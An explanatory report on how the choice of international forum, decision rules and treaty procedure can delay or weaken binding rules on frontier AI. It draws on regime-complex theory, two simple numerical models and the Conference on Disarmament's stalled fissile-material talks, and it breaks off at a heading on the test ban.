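# Forum choice and stalling in international talks on binding rules for frontier AI

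## What would bind a state on frontier AI, and which bodies could adopt it?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few companies, most of them in the United States and China, build these models. Since 2023, governments have discussed whether international rules should govern them. Several bodies now deal with the subject: organs of the United Nations, a European human-rights organisation, a series of summits, a new organisation in Shanghai and a dialogue between Washington and Beijing. They differ in who may take part, how they decide and whether what they adopt binds a state. A government that does not want a binding rule can use those differences, for instance by keeping the matter in a body where one objection can block a decision.

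The duties most often proposed for frontier AI are testing before release, reporting of serious incidents, limits on development, and inspection by an outside body. In 2023 three co-founders of the AI company OpenAI called for an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites (Klein and Patrick, 2024, *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence*). According to *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), Dario Amodei, who heads OpenAI's rival Anthropic, called in September 2026 for slower development until safety work and independent oversight catch up. Amodei addressed developers and did not propose a treaty text.

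### Binding and non-binding texts

Article 2 of the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) defines a treaty as a written agreement between states, governed by international law, "whatever its particular designation". States also call their treaties conventions, agreements, protocols or charters, so a document's title does little to show whether it is binding. Under the United Nations Treaty Collection's *Treaty Reference Guide*, the test is whether the parties intended to create legal rights and duties. A protocol often adds specific duties to a looser framework convention, as the 1987 Montreal Protocol did for the 1985 convention on the ozone layer.

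A declaration is usually weaker than a treaty. States often choose the word deliberately to show that they are stating aspirations and accepting no legal duty; the guide's example is the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment. But the 1984 Joint Declaration of the United Kingdom and China on Hong Kong is a treaty. Provisions of the 1948 Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which states did not intend to be binding, may also have later gained legal force as custom, a general practice that states accept as law.

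A code of conduct sets out what governments or companies should do, and a state that disregards a voluntary code breaks no international law. The G7, a group of seven large advanced economies, issued one for developers of advanced AI in 2023. The UN General Assembly can create a body by resolution, which is a decision by its members, and in August 2025 it set up a scientific panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. But its resolutions on how states should behave are only recommendations. The UN Security Council can bind every UN member, but each of its five permanent members, including the United States and China, can veto a decision.

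A treaty on pre-release testing would bind states, and each state would normally have to use domestic law to impose the test on its own companies that build frontier models. If its legislature failed to act, the state would still be responsible for the breach, because Article 27 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties bars a party from invoking domestic law to justify a failure to perform a treaty.

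### From mandate to entry into force

Treaty-making in an international body usually begins with a mandate, the agreed text that sets out what a negotiating or expert group may do and by when. A group with a mandate to "discuss" a subject needs a further decision before it can negotiate a treaty on it. The Vienna Convention had an explicit mandate. In December 1966, the General Assembly decided to convene a conference that would set out its results in an international convention, with sessions in early 1968 and early 1969 (United Nations, 2008). The conference adopted the text in May 1969, and the convention entered into force in January 1980, thirteen years after the mandate. A companion convention of 1986, on treaties with international organisations, has still not entered into force (United Nations Treaty Collection).

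A state that takes part in a negotiation is not obliged to accept the result. It can argue over a draft for years, obtain changes and then decline to join. Adoption, the next step, fixes the form and content of the text. From then on, the only clauses that apply are those needed before the treaty takes effect, such as those on signature and entry into force.

States sign a treaty after it is adopted. Where the treaty is subject to ratification, signing expresses a state's willingness to continue the treaty-making process and qualifies it to ratify, but does not establish its consent to be bound, as the IAEA's *Glossary of Select Depositary Terms* explains. Under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention, a signatory must still refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, until it makes clear that it does not intend to become a party.

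Suppose states had signed but not yet joined a treaty requiring outside tests of every frontier model before release. A signatory that allowed the release of one untested model would probably not defeat the treaty's purpose, since testing could still begin with the next model. A signatory that helped its developers put their systems permanently beyond the reach of inspectors would come closer to defeating it. Exactly what would defeat the treaty's purpose is open to argument, and a government can end its duty not to do so by announcing that it will not join.

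Ratification is the international act by which a state consents to be bound by a treaty. Acceptance and approval have the same legal effect, as does accession, which is used by states joining a treaty that others have already negotiated and signed. Many governments first need their parliament's agreement, but other states can rely on the consent only once the government has given formal notice, normally by depositing a document with the depositary, the government or organisation that looks after the treaty. A state may attach a reservation to exclude or change certain provisions as they apply to it, unless the treaty prohibits this or the reservation is incompatible with the treaty's purpose.

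A state that has ratified a treaty does not have to carry it out until it enters into force. Before then, the state must only avoid defeating the treaty's purpose, and that duty lasts only while entry into force is not "unduly delayed". The treaty's text normally sets the condition for entry into force, often a number of ratifications. If the text sets no condition, Article 24 requires the consent of all the negotiating states, so any one of them could hold up the rest. Once the treaty is in force, each party must perform it in good faith. Negotiators who want an earlier start can agree to apply the treaty provisionally, although a state can end this for itself by giving notice that it does not intend to join.

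The agreement founding the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China proposed in 2025, is now going through these steps. Twenty-nine countries, including Russia, Brazil and Serbia, signed it in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body*. By 9 November China had become the first to ratify it, according to Brasil de Fato's *China é o primeiro país a ratificar criação de Organização Mundial* (2026). Russia chose acceptance instead of ratification. Its government approved the agreement by decree and instructed the foreign ministry to notify China, according to Вести.ru's *Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ*.

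It is less clear whether the agreement is in force for anyone. The Russian business site Клерк.ру reports 38 signatories and an effective date of 26 November 2026 in *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ*. It gives the same date for the Russian decree, so the date may apply only to Russia. The Chinese and Russian steps suggest that signing was not enough to bind a state. If so, a signatory that has gone no further owes only the limited duty under Article 18.

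### Consensus, majorities and states that stay out

Under a consensus rule, a proposal fails if any participating state formally objects. This differs slightly from unanimity because no state has to vote in favour, so a government with doubts can stay silent and let the text pass. Under a majority rule, a proposal can pass even if some states object.

International law allows states to adopt a treaty text by consensus or by vote. Under Article 9 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the default is that all the states that took part in drawing up a text must consent to it. At an international conference, however, two-thirds of the states present and voting can adopt it, unless the same majority chooses another rule. Suppose 160 states attend such a conference and 40 abstain. Abstentions do not usually count as votes, so 80 of the remaining 120 states could adopt a treaty. If the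 conference worked by consensus, one objection would be enough to stop it. In a standing body that already works by consensus, one objection can also block a proposal to begin voting.

A majority vote to adopt a treaty does not bind the states that opposed it. Under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty creates no obligations for a non-party without its consent, and Article 35 requires the non-party to accept any obligation expressly and in writing. The main exception is customary law, because a rule that first appears in a treaty can later bind non-parties if states generally come to accept it as law. This generally takes time and wide practice, so it offers little help with a technology that changes within months.

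This limit matters more for frontier AI than for a subject on which all states carry similar weight. Nighat Dad, who was a member of the UN's scientific panel, told Stokel-Walker that the brakes are in the hands of "a handful of AI companies and the few governments that host them". A hundred states could adopt a treaty on testing and bring it into force among themselves, but if the United States and China stayed out, most of the leading developers would work in countries with no duty under it. The participating states could still set conditions for models sold in their own markets, but the treaty would give them no right to inspect a laboratory in California or Beijing.

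A treaty's final clauses, the closing provisions on signature, membership and entry into force, determine who may join. Practice varies widely, as the United Nations handbook on these clauses shows. The 1996 treaty banning nuclear tests is open to all states, while a new member of the World Trade Organization needs the approval of two-thirds of existing members. The Council of Europe, a 46-member organisation separate from the European Union, produced the *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* (2024), but the convention's preamble also provides for "other signatories", and states outside Europe have signed it.

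### The main tracks

No single body has authority over every aspect of frontier AI. Several institutions overlap with no hierarchy among them, an arrangement specialists call a regime complex. In 2024, Klein and Patrick expected this arrangement to produce non-binding agreements first, because negotiating and ratifying conventions is slow and, for many AI issues, would be impossible in the short and medium term.

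In *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026) compared fifteen AI governance texts and bodies by their entry conditions, machinery and priorities. They classed the Council of Europe convention as open to states that share certain values, and the UN Dialogue and the planned WAICO as open to any state. WAICO scored one out of five for machinery, which covered a charter, a secretariat, a budget, voting rules and a defined membership. They finished coding in June 2026, before WAICO's founding agreement was signed, so the score describes the plan, not the organisation that followed.

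The table below lists the seven main tracks. A track is a continuing international process on one subject. The oldest is the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), whose parties discuss autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action once activated. The CCW covers weapons and would not extend to testing a commercial model. The newest track is the US-China dialogue, announced on 26 September 2026 according to *Waico*, an opinion article in The Business Times. *Waico* also notes that no G7 or EU state was among WAICO's first 29 signatories.

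| Track | Members | Decision rule | Power to adopt binding text | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCW | States that have joined the 1980 convention, including the United States, China and Russia | Consensus | Yes, for weapons: protocols that bind the states accepting them | Future of the autonomous weapons talks on the agenda in November 2026 |
| UN General Assembly | All 193 UN member states | Majority; two-thirds on important questions | Can adopt a treaty text or convene a conference; its resolutions on state conduct only recommend | AI resolutions so far are non-binding; any member can propose another |
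| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | Open to all UN member states; companies and civil society also attend | Discussion, with no vote on rules | None under its present mandate | First meeting in July 2026; review due in 2027 or 2028 |
| AI summits | States that the host invites | No standing rule; each state chooses whether to endorse the final text | None | Voluntary declarations so far |
| Council of Europe convention | Council of Europe members and other states that join | The organisation's Committee of Ministers can adopt a convention by two-thirds | Yes: the convention is a treaty and binds its parties once in force | Open for signature; not yet in force |
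| WAICO | 38 signatories | Unspecified when Guey and colleagues examined the plan in June 2026 | Its founding agreement is a treaty; no reported power to set binding rules on frontier AI | China has ratified and Russia has accepted; entry into force unconfirmed |
| US-China dialogue | The United States and China | Both must agree | The two governments could conclude a treaty; the dialogue itself binds neither | Announced in September 2026 |

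## How can the choice of forum delay or weaken a rule, and how would one know?

A treaty can affect a government that declines to join it, because the parties may set conditions on its exports and its absence may embarrass it. A government that opposes a binding rule therefore often has a reason to do more than stay out. Its choice of forum, the body or conference in which states discuss or adopt rules, gives it ways to block the treaty before adoption or leave it with little content.

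Political scientists and international lawyers have studied the choice of forum since the early 2000s, mostly in trade, patents and public health. Their theories are better at explaining why states move between forums than at explaining delay, so applying them to stalled talks requires further inference.

### Five theories of overlapping forums

Specialists call the rules and bodies that deal with one subject a regime. In *The Regime Complex for Plant Genetic Resources* (2004), Raustiala and Victor objected that scholars studied each regime as if it stood alone. They examined the ownership of plant genes and seeds. For most of history, anyone could take a sample of a useful plant and breed from it. By the 1990s, governments treated wild plants as a sovereign resource and increasingly granted patents or similar rights over improved varieties. The new rules came from five overlapping regimes,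 rather than a single negotiation. These included the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), the World Trade Organization (WTO) and the 1992 Convention on Biological Diversity. Raustiala and Victor introduced the term "regime complex" to describe the five together.

Raustiala and Victor expected governments to look for the forum most favourable to them, a practice called forum shopping, and found that they did so in the case they studied. Developing countries dominated the FAO, which is open to all states, and in 1983 obtained a text there that declared plant genetic resources the common heritage of mankind. The United States took its demand for stronger patent rights to the trade talks that led to the WTO. Developing countries found this demand hard to refuse because the same talks covered access to rich markets, which they wanted. They tried to obtain through the biodiversity convention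 what they could not get in the trade talks. Raustiala and Victor call this kind of conflict strategic inconsistency, in which states deliberately write a rule in one body that contradicts a rule in another in order to force a change.

The lawyer Laurence Helfer developed the related idea of regime shifting, in which states move an issue to another forum to change the rules that apply to it. After the WTO's 1994 agreement on intellectual property (TRIPS), developing countries and campaign groups took their objections to bodies dealing with biodiversity, plant genetic resources, public health and human rights. Some of these bodies negotiated new treaties, while others issued non-binding declarations and recommendations. In *Regime Shifting in the International Intellectual Property System*, Helfer (2009) also traces how regime shifting affects the way governments apply international rules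 at home.

In a trade dispute, a government can often file its complaint at the WTO, file it under a regional agreement, or not file at all. According to Busch (2007), in *Overlapping Institutions, Forum Shopping, and Dispute Settlement in International Trade*, the government considers both where it is likely to get the best ruling and what precedent that ruling would set. A WTO ruling may help it against many other members, but those members could use the same ruling against it. A regional ruling affects fewer trading partners, and some governments prefer to set no precedent at all. By the same reasoning, a state negotiating new rules might accept a reporting duty in a bilateral text and refuse the identical clause in a treaty open to everyone.

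Benvenisti and Downs, in *The Empire's New Clothes* (2007), argue that powerful states, above all the United States, gain when international rules are split among many separate bodies. Weaker states are numerous and want different things, so they need to trade votes across subjects, as legislators do, and a treaty on one narrow subject leaves them little to trade. A powerful state can also abandon a body that turns against it, or threaten to, which gives it leverage that weak states lack. A patchwork of treaties also looks like an accident of history, which hides any design behind it.

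Benvenisti and Downs list four strategies that powerful states use to keep the system fragmented. These states prefer many narrow agreements to a few broad ones, negotiate in conferences that meet once or rarely, limit the independent authority of officials and judges, and create or move to another venue when the existing one becomes too responsive to weaker states. Benvenisti later described the secretive talks on two large trade pacts, one transatlantic and one transpacific, as a case of "divide and conquer".

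Their evidence of intent is uneven. They cite historical accounts in which Western powers wanted to insulate economic bodies from the new United Nations, but they also accept that much of the early post-war patchwork was unavoidable, because problems arose at different times and needed different experts. They explain the lack of progress since then towards a more integrated system by the four strategies, but disagreement among states would have the same effect. The theory is also hard to refute, because if a patchwork hides intent, the absence of visible intent cannot count against it.

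Morse and Keohane (2014), in *Contested multilateralism*, asked when a group of states will challenge an existing body by using another one. The group must first have failed to change the body from within, and it must have another forum that it could use or found. The existing body would normally adapt to keep its authority. It may fail to do so because its members doubt that the group will use the other forum, or because veto players (actors able to block a change) prefer things as they are. The dissatisfied states may then shift the issue to an existing forum, as in Helfer's cases, or found a new one, which Morse and Keohane call competitive regime creation. Germany and its partners founded the International Renewable Energy Agency in 2009 because they thought the International Energy Agency too attached to fossil fuels. At the new agency's founding conference, 75 states signed up. By January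 2013 it had well over 100 signatories, including the United States, which had resisted the plan.

In this account, the states that leave a forum are those that want change, and they leave to get around a veto player that wants delay. Morse and Keohane expect unanimity requirements to lead to more of these departures, but they did not test this.

The five works disagree most about who gains from a choice of forums. Benvenisti and Downs argue that the powerful do. Helfer's cases show developing countries using other bodies to contest a rule that rich countries had won. All the coalitions in Morse and Keohane's main cases consist of developed countries, but two of the treaties they discuss, on landmines and cluster munitions, went ahead against the wishes of the United States, China and Russia. The works disagree partly because they use different cases, and none of them includes a count that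 would settle the question.

Scholars also differ on how much of the pattern is planned. Raustiala and Victor give more weight to existing rules, separate timetables and the different ministries that governments send. It is also unclear whether a rival forum harms cooperation in the end. *Contested multilateralism as credible signaling* argues that a rival forum lowers the gains from cooperation in the short run but, because founding or switching forums is costly, shows that the dissatisfied states mean what they say. The two institutions may then reach an accommodation that deadlocked talks could not. The case studies behind this argument, on development finance and one episode of regime shifting, only probe whether it is plausible.

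### Six moves

Stalling here means trying to postpone a binding rule while appearing to help make it. Dilution means weakening a rule by adding exceptions, keeping its duties vague or making it voluntary. The theories and the law of treaties suggest six moves that can be used to stall or dilute a rule.

1. Keep the issue under consensus. A state that likes the present situation then has nobody to persuade. Consensus protects whatever happens by default. A UN Security Council committee that lists people linked to Al-Qaida, whose assets states must freeze, used to need consensus to remove a name. In 2011 the Council reversed this for cases in which an independent ombudsperson recommends removal: the committee now needs consensus to keep the name. Morse and Keohane count 26 people removed through the ombudsperson's process between 2010 and 2013, and three refusals. The process began before the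 reversal, so the figures do not isolate its effect.

2. Open a rival track. A second process on the same subject divides delegates' time and lets a state argue that the first should wait for its results. Rules made elsewhere can also limit a new treaty directly. In the talks on the Biosafety Protocol, which covers trade in genetically engineered goods, states fought at length over a savings clause, a provision meant to protect their WTO rules from any conflict with the new text. As Raustiala and Victor note, lawyers still debate whether such clauses work.

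3. Offer a voluntary substitute. A declaration or code gives governments something to show for the talks, and states that wanted a treaty may accept it as the best available. At the extreme, states create a body without the power to act, which the political scientist Radoslav Dimitrov calls an empty institution.

4. Narrow the mandate. A state can try to keep a group to discussion, or to narrow its subject, which also removes the chance of a trade. Raustiala and Victor found that broad negotiations usually reached some agreement on plant genes even when views clashed, since it was difficult to hold up so many other issues. A wide mandate can carry states further than they intended. Developing countries entered the trade talks of 1986 expecting that the part on intellectual property would deal mainly with counterfeit goods, and ended with TRIPS.

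5. Obstruct procedure. Delegates can dispute the agenda, the choice of chair, the list of observers or the wording of the report. Each objection may be correct in itself. But a group that meets for ten days a year and spends three of them on its agenda has lost nearly a third of its negotiating time.

6. Make entry into force depend on holdouts. A holdout is a state whose refusal prevents an agreement or removes much of its effect. If the final clauses require ratification by named states, any one of them can keep the treaty from binding the rest simply by doing nothing. The 1996 treaty banning nuclear tests, which needs 44 named states, is the standard example.

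A state could use any of these moves to delay a rule, but each also has ordinary uses. Requiring consensus can keep the states that matter most in the talks, and a government may reasonably refuse to bind itself until its main rival does the same. A state's use of one of these moves therefore does not establish its motive.

### Illustration: how the decision rule sets the strength of the text

Suppose five states, A to E, negotiate a rule whose strength can be any number from 0 upwards. They prefer strengths of 1, 4, 6, 7 and 9 respectively. There is no rule at present, so the status quo is 0. Each state judges a proposal by its distance from the strength it prefers, and we assume it accepts any proposal it finds no worse than the status quo. It therefore accepts any rule up to twice its preferred strength. State B, for example, prefers 4, so it finds a rule of 8 exactly as bad as no rule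 and accepts it.

| State | Preferred strength | Strongest rule it accepts if the alternative is no rule | Strongest rule it accepts if a voluntary code already delivers 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| B | 4 | 8 | 6 |
| C | 6 | 12 | 10 |
| D | 7 | 14 | 12 |
| E | 9 | 18 | 16 |

Under consensus, the text can be no stronger than 2, because A objects to anything above that. If A has enough control over the draft, it can hold out for 1. Under a four-fifths vote, B, C, D and E can adopt a rule of 7, and could go as high as 8, while A votes against it and stays outside. With the same five governments and the same preferences, changing the decision rule can raise the result from 2 to 7.

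Whether the stronger text achieves more depends on how much of the regulated activity takes place in A. Suppose a rule's effect is its strength multiplied by the share of activity it covers. A consensus text of strength 2 that covers everyone scores 2. A text of strength 7 without A scores 7 × (1 − s), where s is A's share, so it achieves more only if s is below 5/7, or about 71 per cent. If A hosts four-fifths of the activity, the stronger text scores only 1.4. Companies might also move to A to escape the rule, which would lower the threshold. A few countries host most of the leading frontier AI developers, so the gain from voting could be smaller than the difference between 2 and 7 suggests.

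The last column shows the effect of a voluntary substitute. Suppose A persuades the others to try a code first, and companies follow it well enough to give an effective strength of 2. The alternative to a treaty is then 2 instead of 0. That is only 2 away from B's preferred strength, while a treaty of 7 is 3 away, so B votes no and the treaty loses its four-fifths majority. The strongest treaty that can pass is now 6. A has weakened the eventual rule without blocking anything. This requires that the code works, or that B believes it will. If companies ignore the code and B notices, the status quo is still 0 and the treaty of 7 can pass.

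The model leaves out the trades states can make between the many clauses of a real rule. Benvenisti and Downs think narrow treaties prevent such trades. The model also assumes that everyone knows each state's preferences, but states misreport them.

### Illustration: what three years of delay are worth

Suppose a state would lose 10 units a year under a rule, and it weights each year's loss at 0.9 times the previous year's. Delaying the rule by three years saves it 10 + 9 + 8.1 = 27.1 units. Any stalling move that achieves this delay is worthwhile if the state loses less than 27.1 units in money, favours and reputation by making it, even if the state knows it will eventually lose the argument.

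Avoiding the rule for ever would be worth 100, the sum of the whole series, so a three-year delay brings the state more than a quarter of that benefit. If the rule would matter for only five years because the technology then moves on, avoiding it entirely would be worth about 41, and a three-year delay would bring two-thirds of that. Delay therefore secures a larger share of the possible benefit when the technology changes quickly.

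Stalling is less attractive if the state benefits from other states' compliance, or if the attempt to stall might fail. If others' compliance brings the state a benefit of 6 a year, the net cost of the rule falls from 10 to 4 a year, and a three-year delay saves 10.84 instead of 27.1. A government therefore has less to gain from stalling if it fears its rivals' conduct as much as it values its own freedom. If stalling has an even chance of success, the expected saving in the original case falls from 27.1 to about 13.6.

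A body that stalls may also lose control of the subject. In the 1990s the World Health Organization (WHO) resisted a new vaccine initiative, then took it in as a subordinate unit, limited its dealings with private industry and, in 1999, closed it. The WHO had underestimated how dissatisfied donors and health advocates were. According to Morse and Keohane, within about a year these groups had founded a vaccine alliance outside the WHO, with money from the Gates Foundation, and the WHO lost much of its authority over vaccine coordination. A state that uses its veto too often runs a similar risk. Supporters of the landmine treaty, for example, negotiated it outside the CCW.

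### Tests for stalling

A state that stalls will normally deny it, so outsiders have to judge from conduct. Four signs are worth looking for.

A government's public conduct most clearly suggests stalling when its position changes with the forum although the text is the same. For example, it may oppose a clause in a body that votes and call for the same clause in a body where it holds a veto. But such a contradiction can arise unplanned when different ministries handle each forum. Raustiala and Victor found that environment ministries debated the redistribution of wealth from plant genes under the biodiversity convention, while trade ministers from the same governments had barely begun to review the patent rules at issue. *Forum Shopping in the Global Intellectual Property Rights Regime* (De Bièvre and Thomann, 2010) likewise treats the specialisation of government agencies as one reason why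 states use several forums. Concern about precedent, as in Busch's account of trade disputes, could also lead a government to change its position. The evidence of stalling is stronger when the same ministry speaks in both forums and gives no reason for the change.

A state may also reject terms that it requested, for example by obtaining an exception and then raising a new objection. That suggests the earlier objection was not the real one, although interests do change. In 1983, developing countries backed the common-heritage principle for plant genes. By the early 1990s many of them wanted sovereign rights instead, because biotechnology had made wild plants look far more valuable. They abandoned their own text for a substantive reason that anyone could check. A change of government or a new technical finding may also explain a reversal, and an observer should look for such a reason before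 calling the reversal stalling.

A third pattern is that a government supports talks but opposes every deadline. This is some evidence of stalling, because Raustiala and Victor found that credible public deadlines helped produce agreement in both the trade talks and the biodiversity talks. But they also found that texts written under a deadline were usually broad, put off the hard questions and clashed more often with rules made elsewhere, so a sincere government has grounds for caution. A government that thinks a date is too early can propose a later one. If it rejects every date, including those that follow the completion of work it has asked for, the evidence that it is stalling is stronger.

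The strongest evidence of an intent to delay or weaken a rule is an internal document that states it, such as a memorandum recommending a forum because no decision is likely there. But governments keep such papers closed for decades, so they seldom help during a negotiation. They can also mislead, because one official's advice may not have become policy, and a government with open archives will look guiltier than one that publishes nothing.

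*Striving for No* (Depledge, 2008) examines Saudi Arabia's role in the UN climate talks, where it took part although it did not want a strong agreement. Saudi Arabia is a leading oil exporter, and a treaty that reduces oil use threatens its main source of income. It still joined the 1992 climate convention and later the Kyoto Protocol, which let it take part in the negotiations as a member. Saudi Arabia and other oil exporters opposed a rule that would have let the parties adopt protocols by vote. The parties had still not agreed on a voting rule when Depledge wrote, more than a decade after their first conference, so important decisions needed consensus.

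Saudi negotiators also linked progress on helping poor countries adapt to climate change with progress on the losses that climate policy would cause oil exporters. It is harder to judge whether this was stalling, because an exporter that expects to lose income has a real claim to discuss, but a demand that others are unwilling to meet also holds up whatever is tied to it. The answer depends on whether Saudi Arabia would have supported a stronger treaty if the others had met its terms. Its economic interest makes that doubtful, but a state that opposes a rule openly could have the same interest. The procedural record is better evidence about stalling because it concerns how any decision is reached, rather than the content of a particular one.

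### Ordinary reasons for slow talks

Many negotiations are slow even though nobody is stalling. A state may, for example, believe that a rule would weaken its defences. If that is its real concern, it will probably raise the point in every forum and be able to describe a text it could accept. Military secrecy makes this harder to judge, because a government may be unable to explain exactly what it fears losing.

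Verification is another common obstacle. A state that would keep a promise may still refuse to make it if it cannot check whether its rivals keep theirs. For frontier AI, checking could mean giving outsiders access to models and data that companies guard closely. A state with this concern should become more willing to commit as inspection improves. If a state demands better verification and then refuses inspectors, others have reason to doubt that this is its real objection, unless the proposed inspections would expose unrelated secrets.

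A rule kept vague because of technical uncertainty can look deliberately weakened. According to Raustiala and Victor, negotiators often adopt broad rules because they cannot foresee every case, and leave the details to practice. Postponement sometimes even removes the problem. In 1989 FAO members adopted a text that obscured their different readings of "common heritage", and two years later most of the dispute was obsolete because states had come to favour sovereign rights. But a government that benefits from the absence of a rule can keep calling for more study. To judge whether it is stalling, it helps to ask whether it has said what finding would be enough, and whether it pays for the research.

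Small foreign ministries are also short of staff. A delegate who covers several processes may ask for a postponement because nobody in the capital has read the draft. Benvenisti and Downs argue that fragmentation makes coordination harder for weaker states in particular. If so, a government that opens a rival track can cause other governments to ask for more time even though they don't want delay. An observer who looks only at who asked for more time will then blame the wrong state.

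A state still has the right to refuse to join a treaty, for any reason or none, and it may say so from the start. Open refusal lets the other states decide whether to go ahead without that state, whereas stalling misleads them about whether waiting is worthwhile.

Binding states to a rule they have refused is not always an improvement. Helfer (2007) examined lawmaking without the consent of every state, and considered both states that stay outside a rule and states that fail to comply with it. In some areas, binding states without their consent can reduce both problems. In others, states have as much incentive to defect as before, so wider membership comes with weaker compliance.

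Anyone who studies only stalled talks will tend to find the six moves everywhere. If eight of ten stalled negotiations had a rival track, but so did eight of ten successful ones, those figures would not be evidence that rival tracks cause stalling. States concluded TRIPS and the Biosafety Protocol despite overlapping forums and conflicting rules. Much of the research on how international institutions form has the opposite gap, since it covers treaties that states concluded and leaves out those they never made.

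A forum can also look slow because it handles harder disputes. Davis (2009), in *Overlapping Institutions in Trade Policy*, found that governments and lobby groups on both sides of a trade negotiation try to choose the rules that favour them. The WTO's limits on coercion outside the organisation push the most difficult disputes into its own procedures, while easier ones are settled bilaterally. A comparison of speed alone would therefore wrongly attribute to the WTO delays that come from the difficulty of its cases.

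Following one forum over time is more informative. In the late 1980s the FAO was the first of the five plant-gene regimes to move towards sovereign ownership, and it moved quickly because the main governments and other interested parties agreed. In the 1990s, when the biodiversity convention conflicted with the international system of gene banks, the FAO did little until those parties had worked out a solution. Raustiala and Victor attribute the difference in pace to whether the parties' interests matched or clashed. But they add that a specialised body such as the FAO is under less pressure to settle a clash than a broad negotiation with a public deadline, so the choice of forum still affected how long the disagreement could last.

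## What happened to arms treaties in bodies where every member has a veto?

The Conference on Disarmament meets in Geneva for about 24 weeks a year. Its 65 members, which include all nine states known or believed to have nuclear weapons, decide everything by consensus, including the agenda. In 1978 the UN General Assembly recognised the need for a single multilateral forum to negotiate disarmament treaties, and the Conference has had that role since. Its members finished the Chemical Weapons Convention there in 1992 and came close to finishing a nuclear test ban in 1996. They have not agreed on a treaty since.

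### The ban on making fissile material

Fissile material, mainly plutonium and highly enriched uranium, makes a nuclear explosion possible. In December 1993 the General Assembly called for a treaty to ban its production for weapons. The Conference then asked Canada's ambassador, Gerald Shannon, to find a mandate that every member could accept.

The main dispute was over existing stocks. The United States, Russia, Britain, France, China and India wanted a ban on future production only. Pakistan, Egypt and many others replied that such a ban would not be a disarmament measure unless it also dealt with existing stocks. Shannon (1995), in *Report of Ambassador Gerald E. Shannon of Canada on Consultations*, left the dispute for later. His mandate called for a verifiable treaty on production, and he wrote that any delegation could raise the question of stocks once talks had begun.

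The talks did not begin at first because non-aligned states wanted a timetable for nuclear disarmament in return, and the five recognised nuclear powers refused. After India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in May 1998, the members set up a negotiating committee on 11 August, and it met for the last three weeks of that year's session. But the Conference's rules require its members to agree on a new programme of work every year. In 1999 they could not, so the committee did not meet again. According to *Negotiation of a Ban on the Production of Fissile Material* (2013), a history by UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, they agreed on no programme for the next ten years. Under this rule, a state that disliked the treaty could block talks on it by withholding consent to the annual programme.

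China would not allow progress on fissile material without progress towards a treaty on weapons in space, which American plans for missile defence had made more urgent for it. Russia came to support China, and the United States refused to negotiate on space. Successive presidents of the Conference tried to resolve this with a single programme covering fissile material, space, nuclear disarmament, and guarantees to states without nuclear weapons. The table shows how they varied the two mandates that caused the most trouble.

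| Year of proposal | Mandate on fissile material | Mandate on space weapons | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | Negotiate, under Shannon's mandate | Examine topics and proposals | Never put to a decision |
| 2003 | Negotiate, under Shannon's mandate | Examine any topic, without limitation | China could accept it; the United States was reviewing its policy |
| 2007 | Negotiate without preconditions; no mention of verification | Discuss | Never put to a decision |
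| 2008 | Negotiate; members may raise any issue | Discuss | Never put to a decision |
| 2009 | Negotiate, under Shannon's mandate | Discuss, without limitation | Adopted on 29 May; never carried out |

Unlike the broad negotiations on plant genes, these bundles put little pressure on members to agree, because a member content with the status quo lost nothing when the whole programme failed. Bundling also made an objection more likely. If each of the four mandates had an independent 80 per cent chance of passing, all four would pass only about 41 per cent of the time.

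The bundle did produce one trade. China and Russia stopped insisting on negotiations about space, some non-aligned states gave up a similar demand on security guarantees, and the United States under Obama again accepted verification, which the Bush administration had rejected in 2006. The members adopted the 2009 programme on that basis. They then needed consensus on working group chairs and a timetable, and did not reach it. UNIDIR regrets that members treated these follow-up steps as seriously as the programme, when they could have left them to the conference president.

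Pakistan was the main objector. It told the Conference in February 2010 that it would not negotiate before it knew whether the treaty would cover existing stocks. It argued that a ban on future production alone would preserve India's advantage, which it believed nuclear cooperation agreements between India and major powers were already increasing. UNIDIR also cites press reports of an interview in which a former Pakistani ambassador to Washington said that Pakistan wanted enough material to survive an Indian first strike and retaliate. UNIDIR inferred that Pakistan was unlikely to support talks in any body until it had produced enough material.

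In practice, a member may be able to block a proposal without formally objecting. In June 2013, the Conference's Iranian president offered a simplified programme. Dalbert reported in *No action on CD/1952* that no delegation formally opposed it, but the president took no action because some members had not yet accepted it.

In December 2012 the General Assembly voted 166 to 1, with Pakistan against and 20 abstentions, to set up a group of 25 government experts on the subject. The group could make recommendations about a treaty but could "not negotiate" one, and it too had to work by consensus. UNIDIR traces this wording to the nuclear powers' concern that the Assembly, where a two-thirds majority can decide, might take over the subject. The experts agreed on a report in 2015, but no negotiation followed.

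Pakistan's record is mixed on the tests for stalling. Its position was the same in both forums, since it opposed the treaty's terms in Geneva and voted alone in New York. It also said it would discuss a text that covered stocks. That looks like open refusal on security grounds. But Pakistan had joined the consensus of May 2009 and then objected to carrying it out, and according to its former ambassador, delay was itself useful because each year brought more material. The United States accepted a mandate for a verifiable treaty in 1995, then proposed a treaty without verification in 2006. The reversal is weak evidence of intent to stall, because it followed a change of government and a two-year policy review. China's linkage is hard to classify for the same reason as the Saudi linkage in the climate talks. China had a real interest in a treaty on space, but its demand also held up a treaty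 on something else.

The Conference still meets. The Conference on Disarmament (2025) reported to the General Assembly that five subsidiary bodies had met informally that year to look for "areas of possible convergence". Non-member states sent 32 requests to take part, but the members could agree to admit only 16 states. In August 2026 Pakistan took over the rotating presidency. APP's *International security environment deteriorated markedly* (2026) reports that Pakistan's representative, Tahir Hussain Andrabi, acknowledged a long impasse but denied that the rules had caused it, saying that nobody should blame a bus if its passengers cannot agree on where to go.

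### The test ban: one veto escaped, another written in

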